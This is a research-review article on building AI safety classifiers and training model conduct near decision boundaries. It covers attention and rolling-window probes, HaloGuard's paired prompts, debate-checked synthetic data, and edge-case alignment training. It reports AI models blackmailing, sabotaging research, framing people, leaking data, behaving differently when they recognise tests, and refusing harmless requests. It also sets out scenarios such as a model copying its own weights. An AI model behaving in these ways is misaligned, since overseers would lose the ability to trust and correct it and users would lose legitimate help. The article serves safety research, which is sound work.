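The training data included two kinds of hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble attacks. Security experts chose and labelled the short ones, which were requests such as a question about how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax happened or a request to check code for weaknesses. The longer ones were synthetic conversations about security that stayed harmless but resembled conversations that gradually turn malicious.

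None of the training examples was a long input. The team tested the probes on ordinary coding requests accompanied by whole collections of code, averaging over 900,000 tokens, and on harmful requests with similar accompaniments. The table gives some of the results, with "hard negatives" referring to examples not used in training:

| Classifier | Short hard negatives flagged | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
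|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 11.4% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 16.8% | 75.4% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 7.0% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Attention probe with a rolling window | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
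| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens deserve more weight.

### Long inputs

Averaging causes the failure on long inputs. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score 8 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 50 tokens, the average is 0.8, which is above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, it is almost exactly −1. Hard negatives don't fix this. The ordinary attention probe was trained on them and still missed 88% of long attacks.

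Training on long inputs did solve the problem. The same kind of probe then missed only 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much, largely because the data no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

A different architecture, the rolling-window probe, achieved nearly the same result with short training examples. It computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest as its score. In the example above, the ten harmful tokens give a score of 8 no matter how much text surrounds them.

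Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs, because they contain more stretches that could score too high by accident. If one stretch in a million does, an input of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of containing at least one. One probe that relied on single high-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. Averaging over ten tokens makes these false alarms rarer.

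Both solutions depended on knowing that long inputs would be a problem. Kramár and colleagues designed the new architectures to handle long inputs, and used AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs automatically, to search for others. AlphaEvolve found a probe that was trained only on short inputs and missed 4.8% of long attacks, but the search had used some long inputs to score its candidates.

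### What the hard negatives fixed

The effect of the hard negatives is much harder to determine, because the team didn't train a probe without them. Comparisons with models that had only written instructions don't settle whether the training helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about twice as many of the short hard negatives as the rolling-window probe did, but the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 6.7% of them, the same as the probe.

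The choice of threshold had a large effect even with the same training data. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's random seed and threshold by a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. In an earlier analysis, it had counted 50 times as much. With the 50-to-1 weighting, the rolling-window probe flagged only 2.0% of short hard negatives and 1.6% of multi-turn ones, but it missed 16.7% of short attacks, compared with 8.6% under the 10-to-1 weighting.

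The multi-turn figures are also imprecise because the test probably contained only 61 conversations. All the rates are multiples of about 1.64%, which is how much one mistake in 61 would change the result.

Architecture also made a large difference. The linear probe with a moving average flagged 75% of the multi-turn hard negatives, even though similar conversations were in its training data. It was trained by averaging over all tokens, but in use it took the highest moving average. This change let it catch nearly all the multi-turn attacks, but it could no longer distinguish them from harmless conversations on the same subjects.

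Most of the probes still had difficulty with conversations that turn malicious. The training set contained only 41 such conversations, and the rolling-window probe missed about a quarter of those in the test set. More varied examples might help. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data, but they didn't test how much adding multi-turn data would help. Prompts rewritten to hide their purpose were even harder, and the rolling-window probe missed 42% of one set.

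The random seed also affected performance. The team trained each probe with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on the validation data, but another seed was often much better on the test data. The team couldn't tell from the validation data which version would best handle new kinds of input, as in the underspecification experiments by D'Amour and colleagues. Changing the architecture still made much more difference than choosing a seed.

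Kramár and colleagues also tested a method that requires no further training. It uses the probe's classification for clear cases and sends inputs near the probe's boundary, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower estimated error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error overlap. Like uncertainty sampling, this method misses inputs that the probe misclassifies with high confidence.

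## HaloGuard's paired harmful and harmless prompts

HaloGuard 1.0, which Astroware AI released in July 2026, gives each harmful subject a harmless counterpart on the same topic, whereas Anthropic's rules listed harmful and harmless subjects separately. HaloGuard reads a user's prompt before it reaches a language model and labels it safe or unsafe. Anyone can download its two versions, which have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The smaller version's model card, *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, reports a dataset of 1,259,451 prompts. Astroware generated them from a written constitution of 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories, the same general approach as in Constitutional Classifiers.

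### A harmless counterpart for each kind of harm

One harmful subcategory covers choosing an accelerant, a substance that makes a fire spread, in order to commit arson. The developers built the training pairs for such a subcategory as follows:

1. List the words it shares with legitimate uses, such as "accelerant", "pour pattern" and "ignition point".
2. List the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to confuse with it, such as analysing a fire investigator's report or teaching fire science.
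3. Have a language model write a harmful prompt and a harmless one together, with the same topic, vocabulary and style but a different purpose.
4. Check both prompts against the constitution, and rewrite any that don't match their labels.

The harmful prompt might ask which accelerant to use to burn down a rival's shop, and the harmless one might ask how an investigator recognises an accelerant from its pour pattern. Because both prompts contain "accelerant", the word alone no longer predicts the label, as with "horror" in the edited film reviews.

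The prompts in these pairs can differ more than the edited film reviews, in which people changed only a few words. A language model writes two whole prompts instead of editing one, so they can differ in ways that nobody intended. For example, the instructions for each harmless counterpart name four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies or similar references. A classifier could learn that such references make a prompt safe, and an attacker could then add some to a harmful prompt. The developers also trained on harmful prompts that claim official authority or an educational purpose, which should weaken this shortcut, but they didn't measure whether it remained.

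The one-to-one rule applies to subcategories, not to individual prompts. In the source pool from which Astroware drew the final dataset, 231,231 prompts, well under half, belonged to a pair.

### Wrappers, writing styles and languages

Attackers often wrap a harmful request in a role-play, a claimed professional need or an encoding that turns the text into a string of letters and digits. If 900 of the 1,000 role-play prompts in a training set are harmful, a classifier that flags every role-play would be right 90% of the time in training, but almost always wrong on a website where people write stories together. HaloGuard's developers therefore put the same wrappers around harmful and harmless prompts.

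HaloGuard's developers treated writing style the same way. Language models tend to write cleaner and more formal prompts than people do, so for each pair the developers gave the model a real prompt to imitate. Both prompts in the pair then had a similar length and tone.

An early version of the dataset included translations of harmful prompts only, so its text in non-Latin scripts was nearly always harmful. The classifier trained on it was almost certain that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was unsafe. The developers then translated the harmless counterparts as well, and the dataset now covers 46 languages. When they added translations without a limit, harmless ones came to dominate the data and the classifier missed more harmful prompts in English, so they capped the number of translations from each subcategory.

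Translation also introduced labelling errors. One language model refused, in Swahili, to translate a prompt, and its reply entered the dataset as a harmless prompt because the filter checked only for refusals in English. The developers now detect refusals by comparing the meaning of each reply with known refusals.

Balancing the languages only partly solved the problem. Astroware measured both versions' errors on its own multilingual test data:

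| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged, 0.8B | Harmful prompts missed, 0.8B | Harmless prompts flagged, 4B | Harmful prompts missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
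| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

Astroware also tested HaloGuard on PolyGuardPrompts, another team's test set in 17 languages. The smaller version had an F score of 86.1 out of 100 and the larger had 88.0, compared with 87.1 for that team's best classifier. Both scores are identical to HaloGuard's averages on Astroware's own data, so the two sets of results may not be independent, although Astroware treats PolyGuardPrompts as a separate test.

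The developers blame the high false positive rates in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups on having too few harmful training examples. About 71% of the Indic training data was harmless, compared with 55% of the English data. The explanation is strange, because a shortage of harmful examples would normally make a classifier flag less often.

The results are also uncertain. Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, the card for the larger version, repeats the figures in the table but also includes a passage that gives nearly the opposite result. In that passage, the larger version flags only 1.6% of harmless prompts on average but misses 19.9% of harmful ones in the Indic group and 35.6% in the Southeast Asian group. The passage may be left over from an earlier version or a different threshold. The model does worst on these two groups in both sets of figures.

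### Boundary and baseline false positives

HaloGuard's developers distinguish two kinds of false positive. A boundary false positive is a harmless prompt that the classifier flags because it resembles a particular kind of harmful request, such as a student's question about the treaty that bans chemical weapons. A baseline false positive is an everyday prompt that isn't close to any harmful category. The classifier may flag it because of unusual formatting, an aggressive tone or a stray word. The dataset has a separate group of harmless prompts for each:

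| Group | Prompts | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% | Teach the classifier what to flag |
| Harmless, near a boundary | 602,769 | 47.9% | Reduce boundary false positives |
| Ordinary harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% | Reduce baseline false positives |

Here, "boundary" means the true boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, as the constitution defines it. The developers chose these examples by subject and did not check how close they were to any trained model's decision boundary.

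The ordinary group contains prompts about programming, cooking, news and other everyday subjects. The developers steered many of them towards wording that resembles an attack, such as an innocent role-play, so the group isn't a random sample of what people ask. It makes up only 7.9% of the English data, so the classifier's training included little broad coverage of harmless English prompts. The developers didn't report results for other proportions.

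Pairs also affect how developers should divide the data for testing. Each idea in the dataset can appear many times, as a harmful prompt, its harmless counterpart, wrapped copies of both and translations. If the training set contains the French version of the fire investigation question, the English version barely tests the classifier on anything new. If the training set contains only the arson prompt, the classifier may recognise the topic and wrongly flag the fire investigation question. The score doesn't show how the classifier handles unfamiliar subjects in either case. The developers therefore put every version of an idea in the same part of the data. They used 97.5% of all prompts for training, 1.7% for evaluation during development and 0.8% for the final test.

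### XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published in 2023, is a separate test for false positives near the boundary. It contains 250 safe prompts that a cautious model might refuse, such as a question about how to kill a process in Python, and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. A model that refuses everything or answers everything will do badly on one of the sets, and a model that relies on words such as "kill" will make mistakes on both. XSTest resembles a contrast set, although not all of its safe and unsafe prompts are exact pairs.

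OR-Bench, which Cui, Chiang and colleagues published in 2024, is much larger. A language model wrote harmful prompts and then rewrote them as prompts that sound harmful but are safe to answer. Other language models checked the results. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a harder set of about 1,000, and the team added 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the safe ones too. But language models decided which prompts were safe, so some labels near the true boundary may reflect those models' mistakes.

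Astroware compares HaloGuard with other classifiers on seven benchmarks, which include neither XSTest nor OR-Bench. The company used about 21,000 prompts derived from XSTest as source material for training, so a good XSTest score would not show how well HaloGuard handles unfamiliar prompts of this kind. OR-Bench would be a more independent check.

### Results against other open classifiers

On average, HaloGuard did better than all eight of the other classifiers in Astroware's comparison, including ones with many more parameters. The table shows F scores out of 100 for two of them, PolyGuard-Qwen (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3Guard (4 billion). The last column comes from Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha*, the card for an earlier classifier, which also gives results for Qwen3Guard:

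| Benchmark | HaloGuard 0.8B | HaloGuard 4B | PolyGuard-Qwen | Qwen3Guard | Qwen3Guard, earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7 | 87.4 | 74.1 | 68.3 | 80.6 |
| Aegis | 86.7 | 88.0 | 90.3 | 90.8 | 72.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 82.4 |
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 84.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 81.9 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
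| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 96.2 | 88.1 | 85.6 | 86.3 |
| Average | 90.9 | 92.1 | 87.0 | 85.6 | 85.8 |

SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so they cannot measure false positives. A classifier that flagged every prompt would score 100 on both.

The two sets of results for Qwen3Guard have almost the same average but differ by more than 12 points on three benchmarks. The differences may come from Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", which could have been counted as safe in one set and unsafe in the other. If we take the better result on each benchmark, Qwen3Guard's average rises to 89.3, and the smaller HaloGuard's lead over it falls from 5.3 points to 1.6. This comparison favors Qwen3Guard, since a real system would have to use one setting. But it suggests that much of HaloGuard's lead on ToxicChat, which the developers associate with avoiding keyword shortcuts,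 may come from how they scored Qwen3Guard.

HaloGuard also had an advantage on four of the benchmarks because its developers used the published training sets of Aegis, Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and WildGuard as source material. They kept the test sets out, as is normal, but the test prompts still came from the same sources as the training sets. Some competing classifiers probably had similar advantages. On the other three benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard's lead over PolyGuard-Qwen came entirely from OpenAI's set.

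Astroware reports that the smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on the English benchmarks. It flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts on those benchmarks and 22.1% on the English part of Astroware's own multilingual test. Astroware has published two false positive rates for the larger version, 3.5% and 4.7%, and acknowledges that it can't reconcile them. The threshold used for the smaller version's results is also unclear, because one model card lists 0.65, the other lists 0.50, and the developers elsewhere describe a separate threshold for each category.

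None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the pairs. HaloGuard differs from its competitors in its underlying model, the amount and sources of its training data, and its wrappers and translations. The developers didn't train a version without the harmless counterparts, so its results can't be attributed to them. A fair test would replace the counterparts with the same number of ordinary harmless prompts and keep everything else the same.

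The earlier classifier comes closest to a controlled test of Astroware's data. After the company trained Qwen3Guard further on an earlier synthetic dataset, the model's average score rose from 85.8 to 86.5, but its false positive rate on OpenAI's benchmark also rose, from 8.6% to 10.5%. This is weak evidence against the pairs, because that dataset may not have included the full set, but it suggests that HaloGuard's larger lead had other causes as well.

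### Apparent misses and wrong labels

Astroware argues that many of HaloGuard's apparent errors are labeling errors in the benchmarks. Reviewers checked 1,420 of these apparent errors on English benchmarks against the HaloGuard constitution. They judged the benchmark's label wrong in 51.5% of cases and HaloGuard wrong in 45.6%, with the other 2.9% unclear. They judged the label wrong for 77% of the apparent false negatives but only 3% of the apparent false positives. After these corrections, Astroware puts the smaller version's false negative rate at 3.1% instead of 9.5%.

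Some of the examples are convincing, such as a benchmark labeling "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful. Others depend on the policy. "Tell me a joke about men" is harmless under HaloGuard's constitution, but a benchmark with stricter rules about stereotypes could reasonably label it harmful.

Reviewing only the failures also biases the result. Suppose a benchmark labels 1,000 prompts harmful, but 100 of them are harmless under HaloGuard's constitution. If HaloGuard passes 60 of those and flags 40, the reviewers see the 60 apparent misses and correct them in its favour. They never see the other 40, which are false positives but still count as correct because HaloGuard's label matches the benchmark's wrong one.

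Astroware calls its corrected figures conservative because the reviewers didn't check every failure. This suggests the false negative rate might be even lower, but the corrected false positive rate could easily be too low. The corrected scores also can't be compared with those of other classifiers, because those didn't get the same review. A better check would have independent reviewers relabel a random sample of each benchmark without seeing any classifier's answers.

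### Checking generated examples by debate

HaloGuard relies on written rules and a language model's checks to keep its boundary examples correctly labelled. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, tested a more elaborate check. They work at the company Plurai, and their method trains a small classifier to enforce a single rule, such as never revealing where individual employees are:

1. A language model lists ways in which cases can vary, and possible values for each. One value for this rule is that the coordinates belong to a landmark and not to a person.
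2. A program picks one value and a target label at random, and the language model writes a difficult case to match.
3. An "advocate" argues for the target label, and two judges decide whether they agree. One judge is lenient and the other strict, and both can change their minds in a second round.
4. If both judges accept the label, the case goes into the training set. Otherwise the language model rewrites the case using their objections, and discards it after too many failed attempts.

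In one case, the target label was "location not disclosed", but the language model wrote a conversation in which a company gives a customer the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected the label. In the rewritten case, the company refuses to say where its technicians are but gives the coordinates of two service centres. That conversation is close to the true boundary but has a clear label.

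Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 examples for each of four rules and used them to fine-tune GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. GPT-5-mini, a larger one, wrote and judged the examples. The table shows accuracy on examples collected or labelled by people:

| Rule | GPT-4.1-nano before training | After training | GPT-5-mini | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a message repeated three times | 52% | 96% | 94% | 158 |
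| Don't reveal employees' locations | 70% | 87% | 87% | 112 |
| Follow instructions for a research plan | 52% | 93% | 92% | 164 |
| Detect health advice | 80% | 89% | 73% | 200 |

On three of the four rules, the small model did about as well as the larger model that produced its training data. This is useful because a small model is cheaper to run on every message. But with so few test examples, the one- and two-point leads could easily be due to chance.

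The debate made a large difference. In a separate comparison, Mazza and Levi got 85% accuracy on human test examples with the debate, 58% when they trained on the unchecked examples, and 53% when a single language model criticised and revised its own work. The unchecked examples evidently had many wrong labels, and training on them gave results not much better than guessing. Asking for difficult cases near a boundary therefore has little value unless something also checks the labels.

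Requiring both judges to agree removes some ambiguous cases as well as mislabeled ones. It can't remove mistakes that both judges share, which may be common because the same model wrote and judged every case.

Accuracy also rose with variety, quickly at first and then more slowly, as Mazza and Levi used more of the values from the first step. However, they asked for difficult cases in every experiment and didn't compare them with the same number of ordinary cases that had passed the same debate. Their results therefore show that correct labels and variety help, but not whether being near the boundary does.

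### Making harmful examples look real

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, dealt with a shortcut that classifiers can learn from synthetic data. At the bank JPMorgan Chase, they had plenty of harmless questions from real users but few harmful ones, so they used a language model to write the harmful examples. Because all the harmful training examples were synthetic and all the harmless ones were real, a classifier could separate them perfectly by recognising a language model's writing style, and would then miss harmful prompts from real people.

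Their system tries to remove this difference. A second language model compares one real question with one synthetic one, guesses which is which, and explains its guess. A third model uses the explanations to improve the instructions for writing harmful examples, and the process repeats. When Lakara and colleagues let the second model's instructions change as well, it started looking for harmful content instead of unnatural writing, a shortcut that worked because all the synthetic examples were harmful. They therefore kept its instructions fixed.

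They compared this process with generating the same number of examples in a single pass. In both cases they trained Gemma 3, a small model with 1 billion parameters, and tested it only on real questions that people had labelled. Macro F1, the average of the F scores for the safe and unsafe classes, was higher with the full process:

| Task | Single pass: accuracy | Full process: accuracy | Single pass: macro F1 | Full process: macro F1 |
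|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect attempts to override the system's instructions | 92% | 95% | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Detect off-topic questions | 73% | 76% | 0.45 | 0.66 |

Because the number of examples stayed the same, this is better evidence for the method than a comparison with an untrained model would be. But the trained classifier still did poorly on the second task. Of the 200 test questions, 154 were on topic, so a classifier that allowed everything would be 77% accurate, slightly better than the trained one. Allowing everything would give a macro F1 of only about 0.44, however, because it would catch no off-topic questions. The trained classifier caught some of them but also blocked some on-topic questions.

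The experiment tested how realistic the examples were, not how close they were to a boundary. It also used the bank's internal data, so outsiders can't repeat it. Mazza and Levi published their code and test sets, and Astroware released HaloGuard's weights, but in all three cases the people who built the system also evaluated it.

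## Edge cases in training a language model's conduct

The classifiers described so far screen a language model's inputs and outputs from outside. The model itself either complies with a request, refuses it or leaves the decision to a person, so its conduct also has decision boundaries. Developers shape these boundaries partly with examples of good responses and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and training makes those that score well more likely.

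Much of this training consists of conversations and small tasks. In January 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, proposed adding edge cases for decisions with much higher stakes. Its author gives three examples:

- A user argues convincingly that the model should copy its own weights out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster.
- A strong argument leads to the conclusion that the model's real goal differs from the one in its instructions.
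- The model could probably influence people so that the world ran in a way almost everyone would prefer.

The author doesn't want to rely on a model extending "be helpful and harmless" from small tasks to decisions like these. Under the proposal, a program would generate many scenarios around each decision and also vary things that shouldn't affect the answer, such as setting, details and length. The author expects the new scenarios to add little to the cost of training because they would be a small part of it.

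### The fork example

The author used to work on a network that recognised everyday objects, and uses forks to explain why some new cases are harder than others. Suppose all the forks in the training pictures have between three and five tines:

| Test object | Relation to the training pictures | Place on the post's map |
|---|---|---|
| A new fork of a similar design | Barely outside them | Edge of the island |
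| A four-tined fork, if training had only three and five tines | In a gap between them | Lake |
| A fork with two or six tines | Beyond them on one dimension | Bay |
| A wooden, two-tined fork seen from below through a transparent table | Beyond them on several dimensions | Open sea |

A network that has learned that a fork is a handle with tines will classify a four-tined fork correctly, but one that has learned that a fork has three or five tines will not. The four-tined fork is therefore in the region of disagreement, but its correct label is obvious, and a few training examples of four-tined forks would correct the second network.

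People may wonder whether an object with two or six tines is a fork. Collecting more pictures can't settle this, so somebody has to decide how to label such objects before adding pictures of them to the training data.

The same distinction applies to conduct. Suppose developers train a model to ask permission before making payments of £1,000 and £100,000. A payment of £10,000 falls between these amounts, so the model should clearly ask. A payment of £10 is outside the trained range, and the examples don't show whether asking would be prudent or a nuisance. In a more serious case, a model trained to be helpful and harmless might conclude that humans are only a tiny share of the beings it could help or harm. Its developers may never have decided what "helpful and harmless" should mean in that case.

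The proposal's second part, varying irrelevant details, corresponds to giving some of the forks patterned surfaces. The author cites a 2016 project that trained a flying robot in simulated rooms with widely varied walls, lighting and furniture, which greatly improved its flying in real rooms.

### Where written principles conflict

Developers need a way to find the cases their rules leave undecided. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for them by making principles conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that set the two values against each other, plus two versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one example, a user wants a paragraph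 telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats. Following the instruction conflicts with giving the business sound advice.

After removing failed attempts, the team had more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models from four companies answered them, and another model scored each answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). The team calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger one as the disagreement score. For example, if five models scored 0, 0, 3, 6 and 6 on one value, the standard deviation would be 2.7, compared with 0.5 if they scored 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The team counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement.

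This resembles query by committee, but the aim was to find unclear rules. OpenAI publishes a detailed rulebook, the Model Spec, and trains its models to follow it. Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied, and took the majority verdict. An answer failed if the verdict was "non-compliant" or "ambiguous":

| | Random scenarios | High disagreement among OpenAI's models |
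|---|---|---|
| All five models pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The last row is the most informative because if five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. All five models failed in 9.7% of scenarios with high disagreement and 0.7% of those with low disagreement.

Some of these failures came from principles that directly contradict each other. Under one principle, models should assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information. If a request could serve either research or harm, answering may violate the restrictions, and refusing may violate the principle of assuming good intentions.

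Other scenarios showed that the rules were too coarse. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed all of these answers, so the rulebook gave no reason to prefer the more helpful ones.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Each pair agreed on roughly 70% of answers, and the overall kappa was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the plan because everything in it was true, and another rejected it because of what it left out. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, all five models would have failed in 49.4% of high-disagreement scenarios, so the measured failure rate depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined.

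High disagreement also exposed needless refusals. Some larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where the word is an ordinary technical term, while smaller models wrote the code. The request is harmless but contains an alarming word, like XSTest's question about killing a process.

But a search for high disagreement will miss a problem that all the models share, just as a committee of classifiers that all rely on colour would miss the bright red square. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the judges found that refusing broke principles about presenting any point of view.

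Zhang and colleagues suggest using their scenarios to revise the rules, which has to happen before new examples can be labeled reliably. They didn't train a model on the scenarios.

### Objections to broadening the training

One commenter on the LessWrong post asked what the relevant dimensions are. The number of tines is easy to count, but text is a sequence of words with no natural scale. Measuring how unfamiliar a text is to the model would be circular, because it would only define unfamiliar inputs as those unfamiliar to the model.

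The author agreed that nobody knows, but thinks that models represent some abstract dimensions, such as harmlessness or following instructions. Even if they do, training may strengthen the wrong one. A model could have separate internal features for honesty when someone can check and honesty when it matters, and examples of honest answers might strengthen only the first. This would be a shortcut in the sense used earlier, and exposing it would require examples in which nobody can check. After the discussion, the author was more inclined to train for one simple target, such as following instructions from particular people, than for a balance of several values.

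The same commenter pointed out that examples quickly become sparse in a space with many dimensions. If developers extend the range of their training data by 20% along every dimension, the area to cover grows by 44% in two dimensions, and the volume grows about sixfold in ten dimensions and about 80 million-fold in 100. The reply didn't address this directly. The problem is much smaller if the right decision depends on only a few abstract features, but developers would have to know which ones.

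Another commenter asked why anyone who could generate good decisions automatically would train a model on them instead of running that process whenever the system faced a decision. The commenter added that crude examples would be of little use as training data. The author replied that training is more efficient, and that a very capable model might disregard instructions more easily than habits built into its weights.

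The author worries mainly about inconsistency. If most of a model's training rewards seeking power, a few examples in which the model concludes that it would never seek power will contradict the rest. A model that reasons well might resolve the contradiction in favour of the larger part of its training.

### Did this already happen with Claude Sonnet 4.5?

The most damaging objection was that Anthropic had already done with Claude Sonnet 4.5 what the post proposed, and had taught the model to recognise tests. The author agreed and wrote that the attempt seemed to have "pretty much backfired".

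Anthropic's documents confirm part of the claim. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling its tests for "agentic misalignment". In these tests, a model working on its own gets a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report published with the model, also describes one set of test scenarios as very similar to those used in training.

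Sonnet 4.5 produced more remarks about being tested than earlier models did. In Anthropic's automated tests, it refused or commented because it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts. In outside tests of an early version, the UK AI Security Institute found unprompted remarks about being tested in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that also tested an early version, found unambiguous references in 58%, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when the institute directly asked the model to tell tests from real use, the model did no better than its predecessors. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have become more likely to mention that it might be in a test without becoming better at recognising tests.

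Anthropic says it doesn't fully understand where the behaviour came from, but expects that it is related to the wider range of harmful behaviour covered in training. The remarks that reviewers found during training came largely from scenarios about high-stakes decisions by autonomous models, which fits that explanation. But Anthropic doesn't report training a version without these scenarios, which would test it directly.

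Anthropic's researchers concluded that recognising tests explains some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on certain tests but not all of it. The model acted deceptively twice in about 52,000 trials of the agentic misalignment tests. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a scenario as artificial, misbehaviour increased in some tests, but even in the worst case it was no more common than in Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. The post's author therefore goes too far in writing that the model seemed to behave well only because it recognised the tests.

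If every dilemma in training looks contrived, the model could still learn another shortcut, because "behave well when the situation looks contrived" fits the examples as well as "behave well" does. Varying the settings would help only if some of them looked real. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

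### Training close to the test and far from it

Kutasov and colleagues compared training on test-like scenarios with training on a different kind of ethical problem. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, which in their tests blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime in 22% of cases on average.

For the first kind of data, Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the tests. The team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. In a second version, they added instructions that encouraged the model to weigh its ethical obligations, then removed the instructions before training. The model made the right choice in both versions but explained why more often in the second.

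In the other dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks what automatic defences should be allowed to do without human approval. A model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should think and behave.

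| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct choices | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, choices with better reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on varied dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting | about 3 million | 19% |

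The advice data matched the best test-like data while using 1/28 as much text. It also gave the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, where the test-like data helped less. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no test-like training.

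However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Without the final rewriting, training on the advice was barely better than no training, so the quality of the answers mattered a lot. The same rewriting might have let the test-like scenarios work with far less data too, but the team didn't report trying it. The advice also consisted of hard ethical cases, so both datasets contained edge cases, and neither result shows how well training on ordinary conversations would have worked.

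A separate experiment came closer to testing the proposal's second part. Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement learning exercises in which users made harmful requests. Without changing the requests, they added descriptions of unneeded software tools and longer, more varied background instructions. Misaligned actions in the tests then fell faster during training. The improvement came from changing details that were irrelevant to the correct decision, and the team calls it small but significant in one place and substantial in another.

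Training text can also differ much more from the test. The team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

Narrow training sometimes also affects behaviour in situations it didn't cover. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes taking a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuning it on examples that followed a constitution. Fine-tuning that left out a category of safety problems still significantly improved the model's behaviour on that category. The improvement was measured against the original model, so it doesn't show that narrow data works as well as broad data.

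Training on examples close to a failure can also make that failure more common. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic transcripts of a model using tools in adversarial situations. The rate at which Llama leaked confidential information in a test rose from 4.6% to about 24%. Filtering out the harmful actions before training made no meaningful difference. Kutasov and colleagues also found that keeping only transcripts with the right final action reduced misbehaviour only slightly. In both experiments, the rest of the transcript evidently affected what the model learned.

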